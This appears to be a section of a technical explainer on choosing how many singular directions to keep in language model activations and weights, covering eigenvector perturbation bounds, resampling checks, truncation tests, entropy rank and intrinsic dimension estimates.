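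The simplest case has two directions whose eigenvalues differ by g. Suppose a disturbance adds 0.05 to the two off-diagonal entries of the matrix, which were zero. The leading direction then turns by an angle θ, where

tan 2θ = 2 × 0.05/g.

A gap of 1 gives a rotation of about 3°, and a gap of 0.05 gives about 32°. If the two eigenvalues are equal, the rotation is 45° however small the disturbance is.

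The Davis–Kahan theorem extends this to larger matrices. Let A be a symmetric matrix with eigenvalues λ1 ≥ λ2 ≥ ..., and let E be the disturbance. Write ‖E‖ for the most that E can stretch a unit vector, and μk+1 for the eigenvalue at position k + 1 of the disturbed matrix A + E. If λk is larger than μk+1, the largest angle between the old and new subspaces satisfies

sin θ ≤ ‖E‖ / (λk − μk+1).

No eigenvalue can move by more than ‖E‖, so the denominator is at least λk − λk+1 − ‖E‖. For the gap of 1, this gives a limit of 0.05/0.95, or 3.0°, just above the actual rotation of 2.9°. It gives no limit for the gap of 0.05.

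*Spectral Edge Dynamics* divides by the original gap, λk − λk+1, which is simpler but not always correct. Suppose the eigenvalues are 1 and 0, and the disturbance lowers the first by 0.51 and raises the second by 0.51. They become 0.49 and 0.51, so the leading direction rotates by 90°, but the paper's formula gives a limit of about 46°. Doubling the right-hand side of the formula fixes this. If ‖E‖ is less than half the original gap, the denominator in the theorem is at least half that gap. Otherwise, the doubled limit is at least 1, which every angle satisfies.

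The correction matters most for small gaps. The simple formula gave the earlier limit of 37° for a fourth singular value of 5.5 and a disturbance of size 3.5. In that case, the third and fourth eigenvalues are 36 and 30.25. But a disturbance that lowers the third eigenvalue by 3 and raises the fourth by 3 swaps their order, and the third direction drops out of the subspace completely.

The theorem depends on differences between eigenvalues, not ratios, but for sampling error the two are closely connected because the disturbance is itself larger for larger eigenvalues. With n independent Gaussian rows, the typical off-diagonal error between directions with variances λj and λm is √(λjλm/n). Putting this into the two-direction formula gives

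tan 2θ = 2 / (√n · (r − 1/r)),

where r = σj/σm is the ratio of the singular values. The table shows typical rotations for 10,000 rows.

| Ratio of singular values | Typical rotation |
|---|---|
| 6 | 0.1° |
| 1.33 | 1.0° |
| 1.11 | 2.7° |
| 1.05 | 5.8° |
| 1.01 | 23° |

In this idealised case, even a ratio of 1.11 is enough to keep two directions apart. Directions are harder to separate in real activations, because tokens from the same document are related and a leading direction can rotate slightly towards each of thousands of weaker ones. Measuring the rotation on real data is therefore safer than relying on the formula.

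*Spectral Edge Dynamics* instead uses the theorem to compute a stability score for each direction. The score is close to 1 when the direction's eigenvalue gap is large compared with the change from one window of updates to the next. In the 21 GPT-2 windows where the largest ratio was at position 2, the score averaged 0.82 for the first direction, 0.23 for the second and third, and about 0 for the rest. The score is a formula applied to the gaps and doesn't measure how far the directions turned, although the paper presents these results as confirmation that directions above the gap are stable.

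### Bootstrap and split-half checks

A split-half check takes four steps:

1. Divide the documents at random into two halves, keeping all tokens from one document together.
2. Prepare and decompose each half in the same way.
3. Compare the two ranks and the two subspaces.
4. Repeat with new random splits, and report how often each rank occurs.

A bootstrap check instead draws documents at random with replacement until the new sample is as large as the original. Each sample leaves out about 37% of the documents and repeats others. Both checks need many more rows than dimensions. With 5,000 rows and a width of 4,096, a bootstrap sample has only about 3,160 distinct rows, which creates a false gap after about the 3,160th singular value.

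It is better to compare whole subspaces than individual directions. If the first two singular values are nearly equal, their directions can turn freely within the plane they span without changing the subspace. A common measure of overlap is

tr(PP′)/k,

where P and P′ are the matrices that project onto the two subspaces, and tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. The overlap is 1 for identical subspaces and averages k/d for random ones in d dimensions. A value of 0.5 is therefore excellent for three directions out of 4,096 but no better than chance for 2,048.

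The average overlap can also be high when the cutoff is bad. Suppose the first two directions are stable and the next two have equal eigenvalues. With a rank of 3, the third direction in each sample is an arbitrary one from the plane spanned by those next two. The overlap still averages about 0.83, because two of the three directions always match. The largest angle between the subspaces would reveal the problem.

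Yongzhong Xu ran a split-half check on his GPT-2 updates, separating the odd-numbered updates in each window from the even-numbered ones. The two halves had the gap at the same position in 42 of 50 windows (84%). The mismatches were concentrated just after the switch to new training text.

This is some evidence of stability, but weaker evidence than 50 independent checks would give, because neighbouring windows share nine of their ten updates. Halves can also agree by chance, since each has only five updates and therefore only four possible gap positions. If the rule chose position 1 in 80% of halves and position 2 in the rest, unrelated halves would agree 68% of the time.

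It is also unclear which rank the check supports, since the quoted rank of 3 isn't the ratio rule's most frequent answer. *Spectral Edge Dynamics* gives 3 as the most common position before the change of text and 2 afterwards. The check also didn't measure whether the two halves give the same directions, which can differ even when the halves agree on the position of the gap.

### A recipe that combines several criteria

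Saha, Joshi and colleagues (2026) use both a gap and a bootstrap in Neural FOXP2, a method for making Llama-3-8B answer in Hindi or Spanish by default. They take prompts with the same meaning in English and the target language, express the activations as sparse autoencoder features, and subtract the English features from the target-language ones. At each layer, they decompose the matrix of differences and choose the rank as follows:

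1. Compute the entropy rank from the squared singular values and round it up.
2. Find the position of the largest gap ratio up to a fixed cap.
3. Use the smaller of the two numbers.

For the eight-value example, the entropy rank of the squares is just over 3.0, which rounds up to 4. With a cap of 6, the largest ratio is at position 3, so the recipe returns 3. With a cap of 7, the largest ratio is at position 7, but the entropy rank limits the answer to 4. The recipe therefore gives some protection against a false gap at the end of the list, but none against one dominant direction. With 200 at the front of the list, the largest ratio is at position 1, so the recipe returns 1.

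The recipe's formula sets no minimum gap, so it picks a rank in the same way whether the largest ratio is 1.01 or 10. The bootstrap does not affect the rank. Saha and colleagues use it to choose which layers to edit. They resample the prompts and compute the overlap described above for each layer, then multiply it by the share of squared singular values in the chosen subspace. They edit the run of neighbouring layers with the largest total.

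One test measured how far the edit shifted the probability of the first three output tokens from English towards Hindi. The shift was 0.88 with the full method, 0.49 without the low-rank subspace, and 0.05 with randomly chosen features. Restricting the edit to a subspace seems to help, but these comparisons don't show whether the chosen rank works better than one slightly higher or lower.

### Measuring what the model loses

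The most direct test of a rank is to remove the other directions and measure the model's loss. For activations at one layer, this works as follows:

1. Compute the average activation on a separate set of texts.
2. On new texts, keep each activation's component along the first k directions and replace the rest with the average.
3. Run the remaining layers and record the loss.
4. Repeat for ranks on both sides of k, such as half and twice as many directions.
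5. Repeat with random subspaces of dimension k.

If the loss falls steeply up to k and then levels off, the gap marks a useful cutoff. If the loss changes smoothly through k, the gap has no visible connection to how many directions the model needs. Comparison with the random subspaces shows whether the leading directions give a lower loss than an arbitrary set of the same size.

*The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction* (Weilun Xu, 2026) makes such a comparison for the output matrix, also called the unembedding. It covers seven Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, Llama-3.1-8B and two Qwen3 models. Weilun Xu included the scaling factors of the last normalisation step in the matrix, removed components that can't affect predictions, and sorted the singular directions into 20 equal groups.

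To test a group of directions, he replaced the final hidden vector's component in that group with its average over 512 texts, then measured the effect on 1,024 other texts. He compared this with changes of the same length in random subspaces. Replacing the component in the 5% of directions with the smallest singular values changed the logits less than the random changes did, but on average it changed the predicted probabilities and the loss several times as much.

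This is possible because a singular value weights every token in the vocabulary equally, while a prediction usually depends on a few plausible tokens. Suppose a model gives "cup" and "glass" equal probability. Raising the logit of "cup" by 0.1 and lowering that of "glass" by 0.1 makes "cup" 1.22 times as likely as "glass", but moves the logits a distance of only 0.14. Raising the logits of 1,000 very unlikely tokens by 0.1 each moves them a distance of 3.2 and barely affects the prediction.

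For a small change δt to the logit of each token t, the two quantities are

squared logit distance = Σ δt²

change in prediction ≈ ½ Σ pt(δt − m)², with m = Σ pt δt,

where pt is the probability of token t. The change in prediction is measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. A direction that separates a few likely tokens but hardly distinguishes the rest of the vocabulary has a small singular value and can still decide the prediction.

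The models' two most likely next tokens tend to differ along weak directions. The weakest 5% of directions contained several times 5% of the squared difference between these tokens' output vectors. Weilun Xu also compared frequent tokens that were not competing in the same context and found most of the same excess, so it is largely a general property of likely tokens.

The effect varies widely between texts. The total change in prediction exceeded that of the random changes in only 47% to 68% of texts, depending on the model. The 10% of texts with the largest excess loss accounted for most of the total. The results of a truncation test should therefore include how the change in loss varies across texts, as well as its average.

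Weilun Xu then removed 5%, 10% and 20% of the directions, without retraining, and compared three ways of choosing them with random removal.

| Directions removed | Increase in loss compared with random removal |
|---|---|
| Smallest singular values | larger in all ten models at every share |
| Smallest expected effect on predictions | smaller in all ten models at 10% and 20%, and in most at 5% |
| Chosen by whitened truncation | usually smaller still |

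Whitened truncation accounts for how much the hidden vectors vary along each direction. In the earlier example, a direction with a singular value of 0.3 contributed more than one with 1.5 because the hidden vectors varied more along it. Ordinary truncation would remove the first direction, and whitened truncation would remove the second. The better results with whitening suggest that the problem is ranking directions by the weights alone, rather than truncation itself.

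As Weilun Xu recounts, LeCun and colleagues showed in 1990 that removing the parameters with the least estimated effect on the loss does less damage than removing the smallest ones. In 2022, Hsu and colleagues weighted parameters in a similar way to compress language models with low-rank approximations.

The evidence on whether the weakest directions matter is mixed. Weilun Xu cites studies in which removing them at the final layer hardly changed the top-ranked token or task accuracy, though those measures can miss changes in probability that don't alter the ranking. However, he found that removing the set of directions used in one of those studies changed Llama-3.1-8B's top token more often than random changes of equal length did.

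The study's formula shows how large a gap would have to be, although the study doesn't test cutoffs at gaps. The change in prediction grows with the square of the singular value. If a direction affects predictions 100 times as much as a typical one for the same squared logit distance, its singular value has to be ten times smaller than the typical one's for their total effects to be equal. A gap ratio of 6 would not be enough. A drop to rounding error would make the direct effect negligible, but the entropy neurons in GPT-2 show that such directions can still affect predictions through the normalisation step.

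A stable gap therefore need not separate the directions a model uses from those it doesn't. Even the strongest directions can be insufficient for a task. In the final-layer activations of Pythia and OLMo-2, the ten strongest were useless on their own for answering science questions.

### Variance rank when there is no gap

If no gap passes these tests, the variance rank is still well defined as the number of directions that hold most of the variance. *Spectral Edge Dynamics* reports a 95% variance rank of 14 to 19 for updates to GPT-2, compared with a gap position of 3. The directions between the gap and the 95% cutoff hold about 5% to 30% of the variance, so the first three hold roughly 65% to 90%. Keeping only those three could therefore discard as much as a third of the variance.

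The two figures are not directly comparable, though. The paper's main tests use windows of ten updates, whose variance rank can't exceed 10, so the variance ranks of 14 to 19 must come from longer windows. Also, the gap position of 3 comes from the correlation with validation loss, not from the largest ratio.

The variance rank can carry information that the gap ratio doesn't. In Yongzhong Xu's Granger causality tests on GPT-2 with windows of ten updates, adding σ3/σ4 to forecasts of the validation loss explained another 13.4% of its variance, and adding the variance rank explained another 47.7%. Adding both the variance rank and the strength of the gap explained 89.5%. These percentages, like the other results of these tests, are uncertain because the windows were few and overlapped.

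### Entropy rank as a place to truncate

Andriianov, Veprikov and Beznosikov (2026) found in *Spectral Weight Decay* that the entropy rank can work as a cutoff in models trained to have concentrated spectra, although it isn't defined as one.

Ordinary weight decay multiplies every singular value of a weight matrix by the same factor below one, which leaves the gap ratios unchanged. Spectral weight decay subtracts the same amount from each singular value, so the weaker ones shrink proportionally more. If the subtractions added up to 0.5, the values 6 and 1 in the eight-value example would become 5.5 and 0.5, and their ratio would rise from 6 to 11. The choice of weight decay can therefore widen a gap, although updates from the loss also change the spectrum during training.

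In a 257-million-parameter model with the Llama architecture, spectral weight decay reduced the average entropy rank of the weight matrices by a factor of 2.17 and raised the validation loss by 1.10%. In a model trained with stronger spectral weight decay, truncating the matrices to their entropy ranks preserved the validation loss, while truncating them further increased it sharply. This is evidence for using the entropy rank as a cutoff, which doesn't require a gap between singular values.

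The cutoff is approximate. Andriianov and colleagues round each rank down to a multiple of 16 for faster computation, and they report that moving it by another 16 barely affects the loss. The cutoff also doesn't work for the token embeddings or the output matrix, which they leave uncompressed because truncating even to the entropy rank sharply reduced the model's quality.

The models' training also limits how far this result applies. Andriianov and colleagues compressed a 500-million-parameter model 1.89 times after spectral weight decay, but only 1.14 times after ordinary weight decay, when they allowed validation loss to worsen by 4%. Replacing an m × n matrix with two factors of rank r takes r(m + n) numbers instead of mn, so for a square matrix it saves space only if r is less than half the width. A large random square matrix has an entropy rank of about 80% of its width, so truncating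 at that rank would take 1.6 times as much space as the original.

Entropy rank can also overestimate how many directions a model needs, as it did for Llama-3.1-8B's attention outputs, so a truncation test is still necessary before using it as a cutoff.

### Intrinsic dimension and its estimates

The intrinsic dimension can be far lower than any linear rank. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Mabrok, 2026) reports an intrinsic dimension of 1% to 3% of the models' width for six models from the GPT-2, OPT and Pythia families, with 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters. For a width of 768, that would be about 8 to 23, whereas Wang and colleagues measured an entropy rank of 656 for the residual stream in the middle of GPT-2.

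Both numbers can be correct if the activations lie on a curved surface, but then the first 23 singular directions would not be enough to describe the activations. Using so few coordinates would require a nonlinear map that follows the surface.

The estimates are also uncertain. TwoNN uses a distance ratio whose logarithm averages 1/D in D dimensions, so it estimates D as the inverse of the measured average. The average is 0.05 for 20 dimensions and 0.001 for 1,000. Measuring it 0.001 too high lowers the first estimate from 20 to 19.6 but halves the second to 500. Uneven density or the edges of the data could easily cause an error of this size.

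Schulte and Rügamer show that the underestimate grows drastically with the true dimension. Researchers often respond by treating the estimate as a lower bound and comparing only its pattern across layers. This comparison is valid only if the bias is similar at every layer. The estimates rise through the early layers although the true dimension can't, which is evidence that the bias differs between layers. Mabrok describes an hourglass pattern across layers, which also requires the dimension to rise somewhere. His estimates may still describe how the activations are arranged at some scale of distance, but they are weak evidence for the exact number of coordinates.

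### Choosing what to report

The table matches each measure to the question it answers, with an example from a language model.

| Measure | Question | Example | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance rank, 95% | How many directions hold most of the variation? | 14 to 19 for GPT-2's parameter updates | strong variation may not affect predictions |
| Entropy rank | How evenly is strength spread over the directions? | 656 of 768 for GPT-2's middle residual stream | doesn't mark a cutoff in general |
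| Intrinsic dimension | How few coordinates could describe the data on a curved surface? | 1% to 3% of the width in six models | estimates are unreliable in high dimensions |
| Truncation test | How many directions keep the loss within a stated limit? | about 1,600 of 4,096 for Llama-3.1-8B's attention outputs | applies to one layer and dataset |

For compression, the truncation test is the most useful because it measures how much removing directions harms the model's performance. For comparing layers, entropy rank avoids an arbitrary threshold, provided that it is computed on the same data for every layer and always from the singular values or always from their squares. Variance rank works well for describing the data, ideally at several thresholds such as 90%, 95% and 99%, so that readers can see how much the rank depends on the threshold.

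In each case, the result should include a statement that no gap passed, the largest ratio, its position, and how often resampling gave the same position. Otherwise, a reader may think a variance rank of 16 means that the spectrum breaks after the sixteenth direction.
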